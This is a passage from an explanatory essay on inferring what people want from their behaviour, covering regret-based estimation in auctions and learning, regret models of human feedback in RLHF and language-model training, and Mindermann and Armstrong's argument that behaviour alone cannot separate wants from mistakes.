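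### Quantal regret

In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, turned this idea into a formula. The estimate is a weighted average of all the candidate values, where values that imply more regret count for less:

estimate = sum over v of v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) ÷ sum over v of exp(−λ × regret(v)).

Here regret(v) is the average regret per round if the true value were v, and λ determines how quickly the weights fall. If λ is zero, the estimate is the average of all the candidates and ignores behaviour. If λ is very large, the estimate is the value with the smallest regret. A rule of thumb is to choose λ so that extra regret of about 3% of a typical payoff makes a value about 2.7 times less likely. For Ruth, λ would be about 0.5, and her sister's estimate would fall from 70 to about 68.3, which is only slightly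 closer to 60.

They tested the formula on the same auctions, this time using all 1,500 rounds. The table gives the root mean square error in coins.

| Method | VCG | GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Smallest regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guessing 30.5 for everyone | 8.85 | 8.85 |

The quantal regret estimate was within six coins of the true value for about 82% of players under both payment rules, VCG and GSP. The smallest-regret estimate was that close for 63% of players under VCG and 57% under GSP.

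The last row is a baseline, not one of their methods, that ignores the bids and guesses the midpoint of the range they searched, 1 to 60. Under GSP, this guess does better than either equilibrium method and only slightly worse than the smallest-regret method. Quantal regret pulls every estimate towards the middle of the range, which is roughly where the assigned values were, so some of its advantage may come from a lucky choice of range.

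Quantal regret also did well on a very different set of data, so its success can't all be luck. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run 108 sessions of two-player games in which each player chose between two actions 200 times. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and tried to recover it. The error was 2.29 for quantal regret, 3.25 for smallest regret and 3.41 for equilibrium. Quantal regret still gave good results when they searched a much wider range. But in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, smallest regret did better once they used that fact to combine the evidence from both players, with an error of 1.66 compared with 1.94 for quantal regret.

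They also compared absolute regret with percentage regret, the choice that changed the florist's estimate from £6.50 to £17.33. Absolute regret gave smaller errors in the auctions, 6.26 against 7.15 under VCG and 8.02 against 11.06 under GSP. The choice made almost no difference in the simple games.

### What a good learner doesn't reveal

In all these cases, only one number was missing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much we could learn if we had to infer the value of every action separately. They have in mind AI systems that serve people who are still discovering their tastes, such as a program that recommends films to someone who doesn't yet know that she likes thrillers. The program observes which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

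The first model treats the agent as a no-regret learner. A program can then easily find out what the agent likes best by predicting, each time, that the best option is whatever the agent chose last. If every option is worth between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most the agent's own regret plus 1. A similar guarantee holds when the agent's actions affect the situations it faces later.

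The program can't learn much else. Suppose Ruth goes to café A every day. She has no regret if café A is worth 1 to her and the others are worth nothing, or if all the cafés are equally good. Any guess at her reward function must be far from at least one of these possibilities, and watching her for another year won't help, because she will keep going to café A. If it closes, her past visits won't show which of the other cafés she would prefer.

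Abdel Sadek and colleagues also model her as a Boltzmann learner. She has an estimate of how good each option is, and the probability that she chooses option a is proportional to exp(β × her estimate for a). If β is high, she nearly always picks the option that looks best to her. They assume her estimates approach the truth as she gains experience.

Her less frequent choices are now informative. Suppose she eventually goes to café A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If β is 1, A must be worth 0.69 more to her than B (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 30), and B 1.10 more than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a program infers values from frequencies this way, its average error will, with high probability, shrink towards zero. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses, and applies only once she has tried every option.

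This inference assumes that β is known. If β were 2, the same lunches would imply gaps half as large between the cafés' values. The lunches also don't show whether all three cafés are good or all three are bad, so the sum of the values is fixed by convention.

This learner is also an odd model of learning. Ruth goes to café C one day in ten forever, however well she knows that A is better, so her average regret never reaches zero unless the cafés are equally good. Her sister can recover the whole ranking only because Ruth keeps making mistakes that follow a known formula. If Ruth learned to avoid them, her sister would get no more evidence about the ranking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann model doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what is good for them.

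### When the learner is a program

Low regret is easier to justify as an assumption when the agent is an algorithm designed to achieve it. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, make this argument about online sellers, many of whom let software set their prices. They want to infer each seller's cost of goods.

Suppose a seller charges $300 for a used phone and sells ten. It would have sold seven at $310 and fifteen at $290. If each phone costs the seller c, its profit was 10 × (300 − c). Charging $310 would not have earned more if c is at most about $277, and charging $290 would not have earned more if c is at least $270. So if the seller has no regret about either price, its profit per phone is between about $23 and $30.

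Real sellers' costs vary, and each seller has private information about its own. Lomys and Magnolfi show that, even so, average regret vanishes if and only if the sellers' average behaviour approaches the set of outcomes in which no seller, knowing only its own private information, could do better by committing to some other fixed price. Behaviour doesn't have to settle on any one of these outcomes and might drift near them forever. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore estimate the set of costs that would make the observed prices consistent with vanishing regret.

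For sellers who are still learning, Nekipelov and colleagues look for the smallest regret that fits the data. Lomys and Magnolfi instead use theorems on how fast learning algorithms reduce their regret to work out how much regret to allow after a given number of rounds. Ruth's sister lacked this figure, and there is no comparable theorem about Ruth.

Lomys and Magnolfi applied their method to the largest sellers on Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones, and estimated average profit margins of $21 to $51 per phone. These are well below the margins of Gazelle, a company that buys phones and resells them itself. The estimates depend on the sellers using software that keeps regret low. Lomys and Magnolfi chose the largest sellers because they change prices often and are the most likely to use such software. They don't recommend the method for markets with only a few sellers, where other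 kinds of pricing algorithm may learn to keep prices high together.

### Learning by paying

Ruth's sister could learn more by changing what Ruth gains from each choice. Suppose lunch at café A is worth £2 more to Ruth than lunch at B, and £3 more than lunch at C. Without payment, Ruth will always go to A. But her sister could offer to pay her for going to B, and adjust the offer to find the smallest amount that changes Ruth's mind, which would be about £2. The same procedure would give about £3 for C.

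Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) study how quickly an observer can infer what an agent wants by offering it payments in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. If the agent always takes the best available option, the observer can halve the range of possible payments with each offer, so one more offer per option is enough to halve the error.

Inferring an agent's wants is harder if she is only a no-regret learner. She may take a while to respond to a new offer, and her earlier payments still affect her behaviour. She may also have done so well in the past that she could choose badly for a long time without her total regret becoming positive, and we would learn nothing about her wants from her choices in that period.

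Zhang and colleagues solve this by continually adjusting the payments. Ruth's sister begins by offering the same payment for each café. Whenever Ruth goes to one, her sister slightly lowers the payment for that café and raises the others to keep the total constant. Ruth will go to A until its payment has fallen enough to make another café attractive, and then that café's payment will begin to fall. Over time, the average payments come to offset the differences in value, so that the payment for B is £2 higher than for A, and the payment for C is £3 higher. From these averages her sister can learn the whole ranking and the sizes of the gaps, which she could never have learned by watching Ruth eat at A.

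Ruth's sister needs about a hundred times as many lunches to make her estimate ten times more precise. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. If Ruth slightly misjudged what each café was worth to her, her regret could still be low enough for her to count as a no-regret learner. Her sister couldn't distinguish these small misjudgements from real preferences until she had watched long enough for even small mistakes to add up to too much regret.

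When several people affect each other's results, the observer also has to send them signals about which action she will reward. This lets her hold everyone else's behaviour steady while she studies one person.

Even with unlimited payments, Ruth's choices show only how much more she values one café than another. If every café became worth £10 more to her, she would make the same choices for the same payments. Knowing these differences is enough to choose among cafés, but not to tell whether she enjoys lunch.

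### What the observer must already know

The auction example assumes that the florist gets v for each click and pays money for it, so only v is unknown. Suppose she also enjoys appearing near the top of the page, and that this was worth £30 to her over the week. It would have been worth £40 with the high bid and nothing with the low one. With these amounts included, zero regret puts the value of a click between £4 and £10, instead of between £7 and £12. An observer who didn't know about this enjoyment would still get an answer from the original formula, and couldn't tell from the answer that it was wrong.

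The same problem affects how we interpret the auction experiment. Nisan and Noti know how many coins each click was worth, but they don't know whether the players cared only about coins. A low-value player who overbid may have made a mistake, or may have willingly given up some coins for the pleasure of beating the others. If winning was worth enough to her, she had no regret. This is an example of Armstrong's general problem of separating wants from mistakes.

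Zhang and colleagues come closest to doing without a formula. They assume only that the observer knows which actions are available, that the utilities lie within known limits, and that a payment simply adds to the utility of the action it rewards. The last assumption means Ruth's sister would have to believe that £2 is worth the same to Ruth at every café, and that being paid to eat somewhere doesn't change how much Ruth likes it.

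The observer also has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, unless the observer can use payments or knows how the agent's mistakes depend on the agent's values. A search engine can rerun an auction with a different bid, although the result assumes that the other advertisers wouldn't have responded to it. But if Ruth joins the council, her sister may never find out what five years at the start-up would have been like for Ruth.

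The number of choices also matters. The players in the experiment had 1,500 auctions to learn from, with the same value throughout. Even so, the players with the lowest value, half of whom could see it on the screen, as a group lost over half of what they could have earned. Ruth will choose between the start-up and the council only once. She has no earlier rounds to learn from, so there is no reason to expect her regret to be low, and what she wants may change before she has changed jobs often enough to choose well.

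## Learning wants from people's comparisons of behaviour

Ruth's sister could describe imaginary months in each job and ask Ruth which went better, rather than wait for her to make real choices. Engineers train AI systems in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two short clips of a robot moving, or two answers from a chatbot, and ask which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that would explain the replies, and the engineers train the system to earn as much of that reward as it can.

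The program can only learn what people want from their replies if it includes a model of what they are judging. Most of this work, including OpenAI's on ChatGPT, has assumed that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a shortfall called regret.

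### Two ways to judge a clip

Suppose a delivery van is ten streets from its destination, and each street costs £1 in fuel. The value of a position is the total reward the van would earn from there on if it were driven as well as possible, so this position has a value of −10.

In the first clip, the van drives two streets towards its destination. It earns −2 and ends in a position worth −8. In the second clip, it drives two streets the wrong way but picks up a £1 coin. It earns −1 and ends in a position worth −12.

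Someone who adds up the rewards will tend to prefer the second clip. The usual formula is

P(first preferred) = logistic(rewards in first − rewards in second),

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any difference into a probability. Here the difference is −1, so the first clip has a 27% chance of being preferred.

Knox and colleagues instead use

regret of a clip = value of its start − (rewards in it + value of its end),

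P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first).

The first clip's regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, because the van couldn't have done better. The second clip's regret is −10 − (−1 − 12) = 3, which is the £4 cost of driving two streets out and back, less the £1 coin. The first clip now has a 95% chance of being preferred, which seems much closer to what most people would say.

Adding up rewards can be badly misleading when a clip stops just before a disaster. In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, while a second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total because it hasn't hit anything yet.

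When luck affects the outcome, the regret model judges the decision instead of the result. The formula becomes

regret of a clip = sum over its steps of V(s) − Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the position and Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a there and behaving perfectly afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Ruth would have no regret of this kind if she joined the start-up and it folded, because by her own numbers it was the better bet, although her utility regret would be 60. People may find it hard to ignore luck in this way once they have seen the outcome.

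### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues ask what we could learn from an unlimited number of comparisons covering every possible pair of clips if people followed one model or the other. They call a model identifiable if we could always work out the best behaviour from these comparisons.

Suppose someone can refuse a gamble and get 0, or accept it and have an even chance of winning or of losing 10. She should accept if a win is worth 11, since the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but refuse if a win is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who adds up rewards and never makes a mistake will say that winning is better than refusing and refusing is better than losing, so we can't learn from the judge's answers whether to gamble.

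A judge who follows the regret model will give different answers. If a win is worth 11, she will prefer both the winning clip and the losing clip to the refusal clip, because accepting was the right decision. If a win is worth 9, she will prefer the refusal clip to either.

Adding up rewards also fails when a task has no fixed length. Suppose we add 2 to the van's reward for every street, so that it earns 1 instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But the van should now drive around forever instead of making its delivery. The regret model can distinguish the two reward functions, because driving to the destination is a mistake under the new one.

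The proof that the regret model is identifiable is fairly simple. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it was optimal, so we can find all the optimal actions in the clips that no other clip beats.

However, this guarantees only that we can find the best behaviour, not the reward function. A judge who never makes a mistake will give the same answers whether a win is worth 11 or 1,000. We can learn more from a judge who makes mistakes at the rate the logistic formula predicts, because she will prefer the gamble to the refusal 62% of the time if a win is worth 11 and 88% of the time if it is worth 14. Ruth's visits to her less favoured cafés were informative for the same reason.

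### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game about a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the cost by $1. After some practice, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who had clearly misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

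Log loss, which was also used in the tests of Centaur, was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for adding up rewards and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the three methods typically gave the subjects' actual answers probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model predicted better than adding up rewards, but neither predicted very well. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, subjects also tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which is more direct evidence for the regret model.

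The researchers then used the comparisons to learn reward functions and worked out how a van would drive under them. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model led to it more often than the rival model. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the rival model's results, because with the first batch alone its van did worse than one moving at random.

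The researchers had told the subjects what to aim for, as in most of the experiments behind Centaur, so they could check the answers. Ruth's sister has the harder task of finding out what Ruth herself wants.

The regret model is also slower to use, because a program must work out the best behaviour under each candidate reward function before it can calculate any regret. Knox and colleagues saved time by preparing a set of driving strategies in advance and treating the best of these as optimal. Contrastive Preference Learning, a method from 2023, skips the reward function and learns behaviour directly from the comparisons.

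### What people believe about the driver

The regret model assumes that people compare each clip with perfect behaviour. Two of its inventors now doubt this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, argues that people also consider how capable the driver is. A road along a cliff may be the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver.

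Their model scores each clip as

score = sum over its steps of Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s).

Here V_b(s) is what the judge expects the driver to earn from position s, given her beliefs about its abilities, and Q_b(s, a) is what she expects if it first takes action a. The logistic formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If she believes the driver is perfect, this model is the same as the regret model.

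Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should base their answers on what the system will be able to do after training. In a simple setting, they prove that if a judge is wrong by δ about the value of one action, the trained system loses at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20.

The test used a simulated agent that walked across a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. The judges were also simulated, and each assumed a particular rate of random moves.

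| Agent's random moves | Score if judges assume none | Score if judges know the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Judges who overestimated the clumsier agents taught them to walk near the cliffs, and the agents often fell off. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with judges who thought it was perfect than with judges who had accurate beliefs about it.

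To see whether real people's beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and would be dangerous if the car copied it imperfectly.

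After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

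The crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general, without affecting their opinion of this car. However, when the researchers asked what skills the car still needed, the replies showed more concern about its safety after the crash video. This suggests that beliefs about the car did change, though not that this caused the change in preferences.

They recommend showing judges a representative sample of the system's current behaviour. A developer who showed only flattering clips could change people's answers without changing what they want.

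### Asking judges to know less

Even someone with accurate beliefs about a system may not know what the best behaviour would be. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make this objection to the regret model. A judge who is to measure regret has to understand how every possible action would turn out, which is a lot to ask in a complicated environment. They assume only that she can estimate how well the system she is watching would do if it carried on as before. Apart from discounting, their score for a clip is

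score = rewards in the clip + estimated value of carrying on.

The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. This error matters less in longer clips, but a judge can compare fewer of them in the same time. In a simulated running task, medium-length clips worked best.

This requires less of judges, but the score doesn't subtract the value of the starting position. Suppose one van starts two streets from its destination and drives two streets the wrong way, while another starts ten streets away and drives two streets closer. If the judge expects both to drive sensibly afterwards, the first scores −2 − 4 = −6 and the second −2 − 8 = −10. By this score, she would prefer the van that went the wrong way, because it started closer. Under the regret model, she would prefer the second van, because its regret is 0 and the first van's is 4.

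Assmus and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind can still improve a system's behaviour on average. Their experiments used only simulated judges, so they have not yet shown that people judge clips this way.

### Regret in language models

The regret model has also reached language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that someone reading half of a chatbot's answer imagines how the rest will go. Their method, RePO, defines the regret of a step in an answer as the value of continuing perfectly minus the value of taking that step and then continuing as the original writer would. This can be written as

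regret = −α × (log(π(o) ÷ π₀(o)) − D).

π(o) is the probability that an ideal model would write step o, π₀(o) is the probability that the model would have written it before this training, and α is a scaling factor. D measures how far the original writer would later depart from the ideal model, so a less reliable writer has more regret. RePO uses this formula to adjust the model directly, without producing a separate reward function.

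The logarithm already appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, so D is the new part. When someone compares complete answers to the same prompt, Knox and colleagues would predict the same preferences whether people add up rewards or measure regret, because both answers start in the same place, both end, and no outside chance intervenes. Any advantage over DPO in such cases therefore has to come from taking the writer into account.

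Kim and colleagues compared RePO with several other methods on small Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. One of those methods, KTO, draws on the theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The first three rows below give win rates according to an AI judge, and the last two give the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
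| AlpacaEval 2, smaller model | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard, smaller model | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, larger model | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K, larger model | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH, larger model | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO clearly beat DPO, but KTO did better than RePO in four of these five rows. Regret is therefore useful here, but not clearly the best account of preferences. The results also provide little evidence about how people judge, because the training preferences for the first three rows were synthetic, and for the maths tests the researchers counted correct solutions as better than incorrect ones.

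They also cut the endings off correct maths solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the full ones. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score under DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, but left its score under RePO almost unchanged at just over 80%. They conclude that RePO already favours reasoning that reaches its answer. That may be right, but DPO scored 77.3% on GSM8K without the extra pairs in their main comparison, so the size of DPO's improvement is uncertain.

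### A want, or a ranking?

Suppose two people compare a fast route with a slow one that takes five minutes longer. Anna thinks the car has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on the fast route, and she would give up 1,000 minutes to avoid a crash. Ben thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, but he would give up 10,000 minutes. Both therefore count the risk as a loss of 10 minutes and prefer the slow route by the same margin, so their comparisons look identical.

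If they both learned that the true chance was 1 in 1,000, Anna would switch to the fast route and Ben would not. They wanted different things all along, but nobody could have discovered this from their comparisons without knowing what they believed. A program designed to assume they were imagining a perfect driver would make the worse mistake of inferring that they disliked saving time, and might train even a perfectly safe car to take longer than necessary.

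These models therefore recover a ranking of behaviour that depends on the judge's beliefs. We can infer what she wants from the ranking only if we know those beliefs and how she turns them into answers. Engineers may not need to infer what their judges want. If the judges have accurate beliefs about the system, a ranking may be enough to train it well.

Ruth's sister does need to go that far, and some of the beliefs that matter are Ruth's beliefs about herself. If Ruth prefers the month at the council, it may be because she likes the work there or because she expects to cope badly at the start-up. Her sister could ask her to assume that she would cope well, but Ruth may not be able to put her doubts aside when she answers.

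## Whether behaviour can separate wants from mistakes

Every time Ruth's sister has tried to work out what Ruth wants, she has needed an extra assumption: that Ruth learns from experience, that Ruth makes mistakes at a known rate, or that Ruth compares each month with a perfect one. Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't remove this need. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption, she couldn't rule out any account of what Ruth wants, even if she knew what Ruth would do in every possible situation.

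### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns those numbers into behaviour, so it includes all the person's biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. The result is a policy π, a list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) = π, but an observer sees only π.

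Suppose Ruth takes the start-up job if she has just spoken to its founders, and the council job if she has just spoken to her father. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to whoever spoke last | Higher for the council job in both situations | She wants the council job, but the founders can talk her out of it |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
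| Anti-rational, always taking the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| Ignores reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

The planner in the last row would produce the same behaviour if we replaced the zeros with any other numbers. This proves that no behaviour can rule out any reward function if we allow every planner.

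Even the sensible pair in the first row has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. We get it by negating the reward function and having the planner reverse all the signs before it does anything else. The two changes cancel, but Ruth now wants to avoid the council job and mistakes the things she wants to avoid for her goals.

This is worse than the café problem. When Ruth went to café A every day, her sister could learn more by paying her to go elsewhere. Here the sister already knows what Ruth would do for any payment, because that is part of π. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

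Someone who wants to help Ruth without knowing her reward function can't even rule out a large loss. Suppose he has to choose one of two actions for her, each worth between −1 and 1. If he picks one, it might be worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits his expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes his regret at least half of the worst possible.

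### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Given a program for the sensible pair, a few extra lines will run the planner on the reward function and produce π. A few more will define a planner that ignores reward and always outputs π, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does. The absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the simplest pair that fits. The mirror image needs only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth likes the council job or hates it.

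The sensible pair of planner and reward function probably takes much longer to describe than the absurd ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for products, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify the size of the bias for every product, while one that ignores reward can copy the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong offer the claim about length as a conjecture, because nobody has written out a sensible pair for a real person.

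The length of a program depends on the programming language, so we could get around the result by inventing a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. But we would already have to know which pair that was. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated, but that would allow a Ruth who is fully rational on weekdays and ignores reward at weekends.

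Simplicity is still useful to Ruth's landlord. All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so he doesn't mind which is right.

### Is there anything to find?

Armstrong gave an informal version of the argument in a post called *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. He imagines a machine that keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, which makes it switch to button 1. Pressing X again switches it back. We know its entire algorithm, but we can still describe it in three ways. It might want to press button 0, with X forcing it to stop. It might want to press button 1, with X freeing it to do so. Or X might change what it wants.

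One reader asked why we shouldn't just say that the machine wants nothing, like a pen whose tip retracts when you press a button. Armstrong replied that many human values are like this machine, swayed by considerations that may or may not be related to value. For example, a call from Ruth's father might be coercion, liberation or a change of heart.

Another reader suggested that an agent really has a reward function if it works by predicting the results of its actions and picking the one with the highest score, as a chess program does. If so, we could look for the scores inside Ruth's head, which would probably help but wouldn't be enough to separate her wants from her mistakes. Armstrong gives the example of a chess program that overvalues its bishops. It might want to keep its bishops, or it might want to win and have a badly written scoring rule, and the code would contain the same number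 either way. We call the number a mistake because we know what the programmers were trying to build, but nobody built Ruth for a purpose that we could look up.

### Taking people's word for their regrets

Asking Ruth what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour and so are already part of π. An anti-rational Ruth who wanted to tell the truth would always say the opposite. Her sister can learn from the answers only if she assumes that some of them are true.

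Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, one that favours some pairs over others that predict exactly the same behaviour. *Normative assumptions* considers the assumption that people's feelings and expressions of regret give true information about their reward functions.

In his example, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether he is happy with it. His reward depends on four numbers:

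- α is how much more he values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much he prefers saying "I'm happy" to saying "I'm unhappy", whatever he received.
- γ is a further amount to add to β if he received the sword.
- δ is a further amount to add to β if he received the iPhone.

The man says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the iPhone. If he is fully rational, β + γ must be at least 0 and β + δ at most 0. If he is anti-rational, both inequalities are reversed. Neither case constrains α, because he had no control over which gift he received.

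If we now assume that his regret is true, α can't be negative. Leaving aside cases where he is indifferent, four kinds of pair fitted his behaviour before we made this assumption, and two of them survive:

| Planner | Gift he prefers | What he wants to say | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | Yes |
| Rational | iPhone | A lie | No |
| Anti-rational | Sword | A lie, but he blurts out the truth | Yes |
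| Anti-rational | iPhone | The truth, but he ends up lying | No |

We have learned which gift he prefers, but not whether he is rational. To find that out, Armstrong lets the man influence which gift he receives. If he tries to get the sword and then says he is glad to have it, he seems to be rational. If he tries to avoid it and then says he is glad to have it, he seems to be anti-rational.

The man could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. But a planner with a different rule for each activity is more complicated than one with a single rule, so a preference for simplicity counts against this explanation, particularly if we repeat the experiment in different forms. Simplicity alone couldn't identify what the man wanted, but it can help once we assume that his regret is true.

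### When regret is misleading

Armstrong judges that the assumption "kinda" holds. For example, a man who opens a present from a beloved but formal relative may say he is happy with it whatever it is. We could restrict the assumption to sincere regret, but then we would need a complicated account of when people are sincere, and we would lose much of the benefit of simplicity.

He suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation was genuine, which means assuming instead that their answers are true. Another possibility is to look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. In a sequel to *Normative assumptions*, he considers extending the assumption from regret to other things people say.

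He also warns that we need to balance regret against other assumptions, or we might "simply create a regret-minimiser". An adviser who judged his success only by how little Ruth regretted could succeed by persuading her that she had never had a choice.

A commenter on the post imagined someone with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice he makes. We could learn nothing from his regrets. Suppose Ruth expresses regret 90% of the time when she would have been better off with the other option, and 10% of the time when she wouldn't. Her regret then multiplies by nine the odds that the other option was better. The man with hyperregret disorder expresses regret 100% of the time in both cases, so his regret leaves the odds unchanged.

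Knowing these percentages for Ruth would be useful, but to measure them we would need a list of occasions when the other option really was better for her. We can't distinguish a man with hyperregret disorder from one who has always chosen badly without other evidence of what he wants.

Another commenter thought Armstrong was assuming moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Armstrong regards a normative assumption as part of the definition of what someone wants, so it can't be true or false, only more or less acceptable to us. If there is a further fact about what is good for Ruth, we could all accept a wrong assumption, and her behaviour wouldn't reveal the mistake.

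### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) reach a more optimistic result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for heart attacks. If she always knew who was having one, she would treat only those patients, and we would learn nothing about how she weighs the two possible mistakes. Similarly, nearly everyone would convict a defendant who had confessed and whose guilt was beyond doubt, so people's decisions reveal more about their preferences when the evidence is circumstantial.

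Let c be the loss from treating a patient unnecessarily and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. Treating is therefore at least as good whenever q is at least c. So if a doctor treats patients when q is at least 0.2 and sends the others home, c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

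We need to see enough decisions near her threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula shows that 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of estimating c to within 0.05.

The method can also work when the doctor makes mistakes, if we know enough about them. Suppose she looks only at a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, which suggest a 30% chance of a heart attack, and treats him. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which she ignored, lowers the chance to 5%. If we assume that she read it, we conclude that she considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If we know that she didn't, we conclude only that she considers it at least about 2.3 times as bad.

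Laidlaw and Russell prove that we can sometimes recover c even if we don't know which information the doctor ignores, although this takes more decisions and a further technical assumption. If we know only that her decisions are nearly optimal, c may remain uncertain however many decisions we see.

None of this contradicts Mindermann and Armstrong, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones. This rules out an anti-rational doctor who wants her patients to die but keeps saving them by mistake. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that she minimises expected cost, though they acknowledge that real people may not. They show that, under modest assumptions about the planner, we can sometimes learn exactly how someone weighs two mistakes, and that we should look for the evidence in difficult decisions.

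### Deciding which choices count

Economists face the same problem when they judge policies by what people choose. Under the theory of revealed preference, they infer what people want by assuming that people choose rationally. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this assumption a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

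The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed keeping choices as the standard but excluding those we have independent reasons to consider mistaken. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic. We don't infer that these visitors wanted to be hit, because we know they didn't see the traffic coming. Among the choices that remain, Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when both are available.

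If we count both of Ruth's choices, this rule doesn't rank her two jobs. If we exclude the choice she makes after her father's call, on the grounds that he frightened her, it ranks the start-up higher. If we instead exclude the choice she makes after lunch with the founders, on the grounds that they flattered her, it ranks the council higher. The ranking therefore depends on which choice we exclude, and that decision is also a normative assumption.

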